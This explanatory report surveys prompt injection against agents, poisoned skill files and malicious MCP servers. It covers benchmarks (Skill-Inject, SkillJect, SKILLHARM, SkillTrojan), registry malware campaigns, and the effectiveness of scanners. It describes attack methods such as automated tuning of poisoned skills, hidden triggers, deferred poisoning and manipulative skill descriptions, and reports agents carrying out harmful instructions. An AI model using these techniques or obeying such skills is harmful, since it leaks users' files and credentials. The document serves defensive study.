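The most serious objection to training comes from tests with adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise their attacks until one works. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which such attackers easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. A model trained on known attacks tends to resist them, but an attacker can search for text that still works. Anthropic's tests account for this to varying degrees. Its attacker for the graphical interface practised directly on the test cases, but the one for coding had practised on earlier models, so an attack developed against Opus 5 itself might succeed more than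 0.56% of the time.

Developers therefore add checks outside the model. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes, which look for injected instructions in tool results, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the browsing test, it lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a possible solution but noted that OpenAI had said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Even with no successes in 1,290 attempts, the true rate for Opus 5 could be about 0.2%, or higher if attempts in the same scenario tend to fail together.

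### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The other main defence accepts that a model may obey text it shouldn't, and arranges the system so that this text never reaches the model that chooses actions. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. If the manager asks the agent to read Nordwind's latest e-mail and put the payment date in the calendar, it works roughly as follows:

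1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the tool definitions, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from the e-mail, a second model reads the e-mail and extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules before running it.

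The program could look like this:

```python
mail = read_latest_email(sender="Nordwind")
due = extract(mail, "payment date")
add_event(title="Pay Nordwind", date=due)
```

If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the bank export, the export isn't forwarded, because the program has no code for forwarding and the model that reads the instruction can only return a date. Agents that call tools from code to save tokens also keep intermediate results out of the model's context, but in that setup the model may still read the program's output and use it to choose its next action.

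An attacker could still supply a false date. The program's structure prevents untrusted text from adding an action, but not from influencing the values in an action that the user requested. This gap is serious, since changing such a value was the most successful type of attack in MCPTox. The origin checks in step 4 close part of it, for example by forbidding the agent to send bank data to an address that came from an e-mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits e-mail, where an injected instruction could still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. However, origin checks cannot establish whether the payment date in a genuine invoice is correct.

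This design makes the agent less flexible. The planning model can't write a program for "Do what Anna asks in her e-mail" because it can't read what she asks. It also has to foresee every course a task may take, as a model must whenever it calls tools from code. Strict rules can block legitimate calls, such as sending a receipt to an address that appears only in a customer's message, unless the user approves each one. Tests of such a design therefore need tasks with helpful third-party instructions, like those in AgentDyn, or they will miss most of this loss of flexibility.

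Adaptive attackers have fewer options here, because rewording the injected text achieves nothing if the planner never reads it. They have to find gaps in the rules, supply false values or tamper with something the planner does read. Tool definitions are an obvious target, because the planner needs them to write its program and a poisoned description would reach it directly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of restricted Python for these programs, since features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. Microsoft's FIDES likewise uses fixed rules on information flow to block injection.

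Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind because the same attacks work on many models. The 44 attacks from their benchmark that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models, at rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

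## Do agents carry out harmful instructions in a skill file?

Agents often carry out harmful instructions in a skill file. In controlled tests from 2026, success rates ranged from 0% for crudely written attacks to over 95% for attacks designed to fit the skill's ordinary work. Defences against injected tool results are of limited use here, because an agent is supposed to follow its skills.

### One instruction in two offices

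The invoice skill could have a fifth step that tells the agent to back up the invoice folder to the central server after each run, at an address given in the file. The agent should follow this step if the office runs the server, but doing so would leak the office's invoices if the server belongs to a stranger who published the skill. The instruction is worded the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell whether the step is harmful by reading the skill more carefully. It has to know whose server this is and what the office allows.

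An instruction hierarchy doesn't supply that knowledge. If developers train the model to rank skills with tool results, it will disregard the four useful steps along with the fifth. If they train it to rank skills with the user's requests, it will give the stranger's instructions the same authority as the manager's. Designs such as CaMeL have the same problem, because the planning model must read the skill before it can write its program. The interpreter's rules could still block the upload, but only if somebody has listed the servers the office approves.

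In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this ambiguity, and one of their examples is a backup step. They ran each ambiguous instruction with no policy, with an administrator's policy that authorises the action, and with one that forbids it. The table shows how often agents carried out the instruction, using figures from the 26 February 2026 version of the paper. Each model ran in its own developer's harness.

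| Model | No policy (%) | Authorised (%) | Forbidden (%) | Authorised minus forbidden (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | −5.8 |
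| Average of all 11 | 42.5 | 48.4 | 30.3 | 18.1 |

An agent that applied the policies correctly would take the action 100% of the time when it is authorised and 0% when it is forbidden, but no model showed a difference of even 30 percentage points. The models with the lowest attack success rates were no better at distinguishing the two cases, because they mostly declined in both. GPT-5.2, for example, rarely made a forbidden backup but also skipped most authorised ones.

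Opus 4.5 carried out the instruction more often when the policy forbade it than when the policy authorised it. It tended to treat the authorisation as part of the attack, and in one run it called the administrator's policy malicious. This suspicion is understandable because the policy named the same unfamiliar address as the skill and demanded compliance. Schmotz and colleagues tried several other wordings, but none reliably helped.

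Another test used 82 instructions that an agent should refuse under any policy, such as deleting the user's files or sending phishing messages to every contact. In a single attempt, the rate at which models carried out these instructions ranged from 35.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 75.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Seven of the eight models carried them out more often than the ambiguous instructions tested without a policy. The comparison is rough because the two sets used different instructions, but it gives little evidence that agents weigh how bad the result would be. The skill text often presented the harmful act as routine maintenance.

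### Metadata, instructions and scripts

An attacker who publishes a skill can put harmful content in its metadata, its written instructions or its scripts. The name and description affect whether an agent finds and chooses the skill, and can influence the model before it opens the skill. The model reads the written instructions and can refuse them, but if it follows them, the agent uses its own tools with whatever access the user has granted, which can be enough to send files away or delete them without any bundled code.

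A script gives the model less opportunity to refuse, because the agent can run it without reading the code. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, attacks that used a separate script succeeded 71.8% of the time with ambiguous instructions, compared with 53.8% for attacks written directly into the skill file. With clearly harmful instructions, the success rates were 62.8% and 53.7%.

A skill's description can make an attack through its other parts more effective. Across three models, a forbidding policy lowered the rate at which agents followed instructions in the body of a skill from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker also controlled one sentence of the description, the rate under the same policy rose to 43.7%, undoing most of the policy's benefit.

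### Getting a skill chosen

A poisoned skill does nothing until someone installs it and an agent opens it. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, May 2026) measured how much an attacker can raise the odds of both by changing a skill's text but not its code. The study used 100 skills from ClawHub, the public registry of the OpenClaw assistant.

For the search stage, the researchers added a short passage that moved each file's embedding closer to a query such as "travel". With an OpenAI embedding model, the modified skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases, but this doesn't show how often it would outrank competing skills. When ranked against the 20 leading skills in the same category, modified skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%, compared with about 50% and 15% expected by chance. When the researchers imitated ClawHub's own ranking,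 which also counts downloads, an attacker's version with an average number of downloads still won 74% of comparisons.

For the selection stage, they offered an agent two versions of a skill that differed by one sentence in the description. The added sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was trustworthy or actively maintained. Over 2,000 trials for each of four models, agents chose the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Part of this preference may be for a longer description, because nothing was added to the original to match the length. The trials also offered only two candidates, while a registry search may return many, so the 77.6% can't be combined with the search figures to calculate a skill's overall chance of being chosen.

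*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) reports that ordinary wording that suits the task can also sway which skill an agent chooses, so filtering out boastful wording would not solve the problem. It proposes that the registry rewrite every description in a fixed format, based on the skill's documentation. False claims in the documentation could survive this, and heavy rewriting could remove real differences between skills. Zheng and colleagues found that descriptions rewritten from the full text made search more accurate, so a registry might have reason to rewrite them even apart from security.

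### Attacks fitted to the skill

*SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of poisoned skills. One model rewrites a skill so that running the attacker's script looks like part of the normal work. An agent then attempts a task with the skill, another model reports whether the script ran, and the process repeats with that feedback. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers applied this method to 100 ClawHub skills in Claude Code. The script ran in 97.2% of attempts with GLM-4.7, 94.7% with MiniMax-M2.1, 83.8% with GPT-5-mini and 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a sample of 30 skills, the rate for newer models ranged from 95.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.7% for GPT-5.4.

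These rates count an attack as successful once the script runs, even if a lack of permission or network access would then prevent harm. They also come from testing skills on the same model and task that the software had used to tune them. An attacker can test skills on a public model but can't know what users will ask. When Jia and colleagues tried 20 other tasks per skill with GLM-4.7, success rates fell from 95–98% to 70–80%, depending on the type of harm. Skills tuned on GLM-4.7 worked 35.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without further changes.

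Malicious commands written openly into the skill file failed every time with all ten models. Malicious skills that the researchers collected from public sources mostly failed too, because agents refused or ignored the harmful part. Skill-Inject reported high success rates for plainly harmful acts, but the instructions for those acts usually came with a plausible reason. Agents appear to react more to how an instruction looks than to what it does. Jia and colleagues also reused Skill-Inject's skills and scripts and changed only the written instructions, which raised the average attack success rate across four models from 32.3% to 69.1%. Tests that use handwritten attacks therefore understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

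### Differences between agents

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLHARM*, used a stricter measure. A program checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether private data had reached the attacker's address. Of the benchmark's 879 attacks on 71 skills, 687 are meant to cause harm during the current task and the other 192 when a later task reuses the skill.

| Model and harness | Immediate harm (%) | Agent refused (%) | Deferred harm (%) | Agent refused (%) |
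|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 86.3 | 2.8 | 69.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 81.4 | 4.6 | 65.6 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 63.8 | 0.6 | 45.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, OpenCode | 53.9 | 5.8 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 52.4 | 25.3 | 51.6 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.2, OpenCode | 52.0 | 3.2 | 42.4 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenCode | 48.8 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 27.4 | 37.8 | 9.4 | 14.1 |

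The researchers placed attacks only in files that agents often reach during normal work, so the rates don't apply to every file in a skill. They also discarded faulty attacks after trial runs with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which may have favoured attacks that work on those two models.

We can learn little about a model from a single rate. GPT-5.4 scored 86.3% here, in Codex, but 28.7% in Jia and colleagues' test, in Claude Code, even though their test required only that a script run. The attacks and skills also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone. When Jia and colleagues moved their own attacks from Claude Code to OpenClaw, none of the four models' rates changed by more than four points. None of these benchmarks also placed attacks in tool results, so they don't measure how much more dangerous a skill is than a tool's output for the same agent.

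The rates could be lower in an office where someone has to approve the agent's actions. All three benchmarks ran automatically in isolated containers, and none measured how often a user would reject an action. A confirmation prompt would probably help more against an upload to an unknown address than against `match.py`, which the manager expects the agent to run. Stricter default permissions would also make some successful attacks harmless.

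The latest Claude and GPT models in these tests are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so newer models may do better too. The newer models' resistance to injected tool results is weak evidence that they would resist harmful instructions in a skill file, because developers want a model to follow its skills.

### Harm that comes later

Some skills are harmful only for certain requests. *SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such a skill using a trigger predicate, a function that is true only for requests the attacker has chosen. For all other requests, the modified skill must behave like the original. When the predicate is true, normal use of the skill also runs the attacker's program, while the user still receives a correct answer.

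Testing a skill before adopting it is weak protection against harmful instructions that apply only under a certain condition. If one request in 1,000 meets the condition, 100 test requests will all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An attacker can also choose a condition that testers are unlikely to think of.

In Ning and colleagues' deferred attacks, the first task appears to go normally while the skill's stored files change in the background, and the harm follows in a later session. Agents rarely refused, probably because neither session contains both the change and its consequence. Only 9.4% of Opus 4.7's runs ended in harm, but this is not very reassuring, because the rate was 41.5% among runs in which it used the poisoned file, almost the same as for immediate attacks (41.3%). The two deferred figures imply that it used the file in only about 23% of runs. The deferred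 attacks cover just 12 pairs of tasks and one way of changing the files, so other variants could succeed more or less often.

An agent that writes its own skills could poison its library without installing anything. Suppose the office manager's agent obeys the newsletter's footer, adds the webinar to the calendar, and then saves its procedure for summarising e-mail as a skill. The saved procedure might include adding the magazine's webinars, and the agent would then follow that step whenever it used the skill, even after the newsletter was gone. In Ning and colleagues' deferred attacks, the harmful text is also in the library before the second task begins, but it got there through a published skill. Their rates therefore don't show how often an agent would save such a step itself.

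Rerunning old tasks with known answers would often miss a planted step. Ning and colleagues compared results for six combinations of model and harness, and in five of them poisoned skills changed the success rate on the user's task by about six percentage points or less. Averaged over all six, both the task and the attack succeeded in 30.1% of runs with immediate harm. An agent using a poisoned skill could give every invoice in two past months the correct status and still copy the folder to a stranger's server. To catch that, the office would also have to check which files the agent changed and where it sent data.

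## How do malicious skills and tool servers reach users?

The best-documented route for a malicious skill is a public registry. An attacker publishes the skill under a tempting or familiar name, people install it, and it acts with the access they have given their agent. The share of skills classed as malicious in 2026 surveys ranged from 0.16% to about 17%, depending heavily on the registry, the date and the standard of proof.

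### From a registry to the user's files

Suppose the office manager searches a registry for a skill that reconciles invoices and finds `invoice-reconciliation-pro`, which could be an improved version of a well-known skill or an attacker's copy. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, the OpenClaw assistant's registry, according to The Hacker News. Many installs don't prove that a skill is safe. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by the security company Snyk, warn that attackers can inflate download counts. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that a security company's harmless test skill reached 26,000 agents by the company's own count.

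A malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the operating system, because it works through the agent. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such a skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. If the skill made the agent send emails, the mail service would have little reason to suspect that the user hadn't asked for them.

Software developers have faced similar attacks for years on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. A package can run code as soon as a developer installs it, and attackers often choose a name one letter away from a popular package's name, which is called typosquatting. In 2018, Docker Hub, a registry of ready-made software environments, removed 17 malicious entries that posed as common programs such as MySQL, after more than 5 million downloads, according to *Trust Without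 Verification* (2026).

Malicious skills attack partly through prose addressed to the agent or the user. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 632 harmful or unsafe features in 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% of them in the `SKILL.md` file and only 8.5% in executable code. Not all of that 84.2% is prose, because a `SKILL.md` file can also contain commands. Still, a tool that looks for malicious programs may find nothing. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. Its text told users to download and run a program from elsewhere.

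According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), an install command often looks for a name in an index of skills and, if it finds nothing, silently tries npm or PyPI. Whoever owns that name there then supplies what the user installs.

An attacker may not need a registry to deliver malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the company Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary guidelines for a coding agent but told the agent to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knew how the file had got there, though websites can save files to that folder without asking.

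### ClawHavoc

The first large malicious campaign on a skill registry took place on ClawHub in early 2026, when the registry was growing fast. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the number of new skills per day was flat until mid-January and reached several hundred by early February.

The security company Koi then used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, and a researcher checked every finding. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. They posed as tools that OpenClaw users were likely to want, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 connectors to Google's office software. Another 29 used variants of ClawHub's name.

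The skills had professional-looking documentation with a prerequisites section that told the reader to install another program. That program stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets. The trick could work on a user who followed the setup steps or an agent that carried them out unasked.

On 2 February VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported that all 314 skills it had analysed from a single ClawHub account were malicious. They covered many of the same subjects as the ClawHavoc skills and used the same method, so many of them are probably included in both counts.

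Removing a malicious skill didn't always stop the attacker. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as the official command-line tool for the ClawHub registry. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but by then a variant under a slightly different name had nearly 100 installs. OpenClaw soon arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on the registry, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

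By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The malicious count had more than doubled in about two weeks, but its share of the registry had fallen from 11.9% to 7.7% because the registry grew faster. Some later counts came close to 1,200. These totals can include skills since removed from the registry, so dividing them by the number currently listed would give a misleading rate.

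Malicious OpenClaw skills kept appearing after ClawHavoc. In November the security company Acronis reported more than 575, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). That is fewer than Koi reported in February, but it doesn't necessarily mean the problem has shrunk, because the companies may have searched different sets of skills. None of these counts measures how many people ran the malware.

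### Skills that turned malicious later

The ClawHavoc skills relied on users not looking closely. A second campaign, on the registry skills.sh, could have got past a careful user, because the skills were harmless at first. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from archived pages and the history of the files:

- **2 July 2026:** The attacker registered a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole project, including its genuine skills.
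- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh. They were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.
- **11 July:** The attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. They were eighth on the registry's trending list that day.
- **1 August:** Zenity noticed the skills, which were still trending.
- **2 August:** Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

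The installs that the skills gained while they were clean still counted after they turned malicious, much as a user's approval of an MCP server may still stand after its tool descriptions change. A user who had read every file on 10 July would have found nothing wrong with the skills themselves. On 12 July the main skill files still described ordinary work. The harmful instructions were in a separate document that the agent would open only to install or start Paperclip, so progressive disclosure kept them out of the file a reviewer would read first. The attackers wanted to steal passwords and access keys from developers' computers.

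By the time the skills were removed, they had more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity stresses that this is not a number of users. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so people or programs had evidently installed the six as a set. In later records, individual skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs, so the 1.7 million probably represents fewer than 300,000 installations of the set. One person can install the set several times, and automated systems can install it too, so the number of victims is unknown.

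The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second in under one, while the skills remained malicious and available for about three weeks. This is only one attacker, but the packages and the skills served the same purpose, so the difference suggests that people and software watch PyPI much more closely than they watched skills.sh.

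Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty names, which it thinks attackers were saving for later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

Attackers have since kept copying well-known skills. In a campaign called TrojanPony, which began in July, they add words such as "improved" to the name and leave the skill mostly working as users expect. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the security company AIR counted 487 public repositories with the malware on 26 November. The count includes infected apps and a fake version of a computer game as well as skills. Twenty of the repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so checking the publisher's name would not have protected users in those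 cases.

### A malicious MCP server

Malicious tool servers can reach users in the same way. In September 2025, security researchers reported that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` was secretly copying its users' e-mail. The package let an agent send messages through the mail service Postmark, but Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next one added a hidden recipient to every message. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week at the time.

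This attack did not depend on deceiving the model, so an agent that resists every prompt injection would have been just as exposed. If the office manager's agent had used the server to send Nordwind a payment reminder, the agent would have made the correct tool call with the correct recipient, and the server would have reported success. The manager could have noticed the problem only by checking what the mail service sent or by comparing the new version of the package with the old one.

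Skills can carry out the same attack. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, called `email`, also sent hidden copies of all messages to an attacker. A skill's scripts run on the user's computer, while an MCP server may run on someone else's, where it can misuse only the data and permissions it receives. But many users run MCP servers locally from npm packages, as they did with `postmark-mcp`, and these servers may be able to read users' files too.

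### How common are malicious skills?

The highest estimate comes from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in early February, according to Unit 42. The largest survey is by another security company, ESET, reported in Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). The table lists the surveys with exact or approximate counts.

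| Survey | Skills from | Malicious skills | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub, early February | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9 |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9 |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 | 7.7 |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | March to May | Over 3,000 of nearly 900,000 | 0.3 |

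Koi's initial rate is about 75 times as high as Liu and colleagues' rate, mostly because a few attackers publish on a large scale. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their malicious skills to one publisher, and excluding that publisher leaves 72 malicious skills, or 0.07%. Koi's rate is then only about three times as high. A survey's result therefore depends largely on whether it samples a registry during a campaign. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, before researchers had exposed ClawHavoc, and from two sites that index skills on GitHub instead of accepting uploads.

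Liu and colleagues also required the most proof. Software first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each of these in a sandbox with fake passwords and access keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two people then examined those independently, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it to be. Many of the skills ruled out were legitimate security tools, which normally handle passwords or test for weaknesses.

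The 0.16% is best understood as a lower bound, because this method produces few false positives but misses attacks. Each skill had only 60 seconds to run. When the researchers examined a sample of 413 skills that had looked suspicious but not been confirmed as malicious, 1.9% were missed attacks. If the same share holds for all 4,130 such skills, the total rises from 157 to about 235, or 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never fired during the test. If all skills with such triggers were malicious, the rate would exceed 4%, but a trigger that never fires is weak evidence of bad intent.

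The difference between Koi and Snyk is harder to explain, because they examined much the same registry at about the same time. Snyk's data was a historical copy of ClawHub that included removed skills, which should have raised its count, if anything. The more likely reason is that Snyk counted only skills its staff had confirmed by hand, and the company acknowledges that its count is too low. Its scanner flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills for suspicious downloads, the method used in ClawHavoc, and that share is close to Koi's 11.9%. VirusTotal's 314 malicious skills from one account also suggest a higher figure. Koi's figure is therefore probably closer than Snyk's 1.9% to the true share of malicious skills on ClawHub in early February.

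Between March and May, the number of malicious skills ESET had found rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The number it had scanned rose faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Skills may have become safer on average, or ESET may just have started with riskier sources.

VirusTotal's October 2026 study, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. It is useful for studying how attacks work, but its share of malicious skills can't be used to estimate the share in a whole registry, because people are more likely to submit a file if they already suspect it.

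Only the survey by Liu and colleagues comes from university researchers. Koi, Snyk, Bitdefender, ESET, Acronis, AIR and Zenity all sell security products, as does VirusTotal's owner, Google. They benefit when customers consider skills dangerous, which is a reason to check their figures but not to dismiss them. Koi published the names of all 341 skills, and other companies found the same campaign independently. Registries also removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported.

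A low rate of malicious skills across a registry may not mean that a user's risk is low, because people don't choose skills at random. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh in early 2026, which suggested that popularity offered some protection. But by July, a malicious set of skills was on the same registry's trending list.

### Careless skills

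Many more skills have security weaknesses than are malicious, so the share with weaknesses shouldn't be quoted as the share that is malicious. Researchers in an earlier study collected 42,447 skills and flagged potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of those they analysed. Liu and colleagues point out that such a figure doesn't distinguish attacks from developers' mistakes. In Snyk's data, the scanner flagged at least one critical issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share that people confirmed as malicious.

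Careless skills can leak both their authors' and their users' passwords and access keys. Some authors leave their own keys in the files they publish. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found secrets in 34 ClawHub skills, though not always by accident, since attackers also embed keys that their own programs need. Users' keys are at risk more often. The same scan flagged 7.1% of ClawHub skills for handling credentials insecurely, for example by asking the user to paste a key into the conversation or by placing it in a command. The key then stays in the context window as plain text, and an instruction hidden in the next web page the agent reads could try to make it send the key elsewhere.

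A skill can also make its users depend on something its author doesn't control. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes a skill that told agents to run an npm package that didn't exist, apparently because a language model had invented the name. People had copied the skill into 237 repositories without noticing the mistake. A researcher at Aikido, a security company, registered the name before an attacker could and saw one to four downloads a day. Registry mirrors and security scanners usually download a new package only on its first day, so he concluded that the later downloads came from agents following the skill. An attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on the users' computers.

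Other skills download new instructions or code each time they run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub skills. One of these skills fetched its own instructions from a website every few hours, so whoever ran the website could change what all its users' agents did. Developers may only want to save users the trouble of updating, but an attacker who takes over the website gains the same control.

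## How well do scanning, sandboxing and permissions protect users?

Scanners catch many malicious skills, but attackers can disguise a skill so that most scanners pass it, and a skill that passes can turn harmful later. Limits on what the agent can reach still help in both cases, but the skill format doesn't require them, and in Claude Code the user has to turn some of them on.

### Publisher identity, signatures and pinned versions

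A registry can first try to stop attackers by checking who is publishing, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) reports that no skill marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts, but before the campaign nobody could have told these accounts from those of honest newcomers. OpenAI had stricter rules for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of extension that ran from 2023 to 2024. Plugins had to pass automated and human review before publication.

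Signatures would make a skill's publisher easier to verify. The publisher signs the skill with a private key, and the harness uses the matching public key to confirm that the files came from that publisher and haven't been altered. Li and colleagues expect signatures and verified ownership of names to prevent typosquatting, and they cite an NVIDIA registry that scans and signs skills as evidence that the approach is practical. But an attacker could still register a similar name under their own identity, so these measures may deter typosquatting rather than prevent it. A signature also doesn't show that a skill is safe, because an honest developer can sign a carelessly written skill and an attacker who steals a developer's keys can sign a malicious one.

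Pinning ties the user's approval to one version of a skill. At present, approval covers the skill itself, so it still applies if someone later changes the files. A harness could store a hash, a short code computed from the files, and ask for approval again when the files change, as it can for tool definitions. That would have protected people who installed the copied Paperclip skills while they were clean. But every legitimate update would also trigger a request. Li and colleagues suggest asking only about changes above a certain size, but a single added sentence can make a skill harmful.

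A pinned skill can still download unpinned code. In January 2026, SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that used an outside Python package without specifying a version. The script fetches the newest version each time it runs, so a reviewer may find nothing wrong because the harmful version does not exist yet. Skill authors can prevent this with almost no effort by specifying an exact version.

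Removing a skill from a registry does not delete the copies people have already installed. After Vercel and GitHub took down the malicious Paperclip skills, copies remained in other repositories, on a site that had mirrored the listing, and on users' computers. A skill is a folder that the user copies, and the format has no way to withdraw a copy.

### What scanners catch

A registry or a user can run a scanner on a skill's files before anyone installs it. A rule-based scanner searches for known patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It is fast and consistent, but a harmful request in ordinary prose may not match any rule. A model-based scanner uses a language model to check whether the skill's instructions and scripts fit its stated purpose. It handles unfamiliar wording better, but text in the skill can mislead it, and it often flags legitimate skills that install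 software or ask for an access key.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub, 27 came from the scanners' own test suites, and a language model wrote the other 3,214. Software ran each generated skill in a sandbox to check for signs of the intended attack. The table shows six of the twelve scanner configurations.

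| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and model | 98.4 | 23.4 |
| Cisco, rules and model | 92.7 | 36.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, model | 86.6 | 15.5 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6 | 9.6 |
| Snyk Agent Scan, rules | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| VirusTotal, many antivirus engines | 21.6 | 0.1 |

Scanners that use a model catch far more malicious skills than those that don't, but they also flag many harmless ones. Sentry, the strongest scanner, caught 97.6% of the attacks delivered through written instructions, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. That description does fit some other scanners. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in instructions, while Cisco's rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%.

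The ranking is very different on the 703 real skills alone. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them, because most deliver malware and it caught 99.3% of those that do. It caught only three of the 33 that steal credentials. Two accounts published 81% of the real skills, so a test on them mostly measures how well a scanner handles a few campaigns. The generated skills cover many more types of attack, but they may not resemble what attackers write next.

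VirusTotal's low rate of false alarms is also partly due to how Guo and colleagues chose the harmless skills. They took the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the registry's screening, which partly relies on VirusTotal.

A detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection defence that researchers tested on skills, flagged every malicious skill in the benchmark, but it also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

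### Connecting evidence from several files

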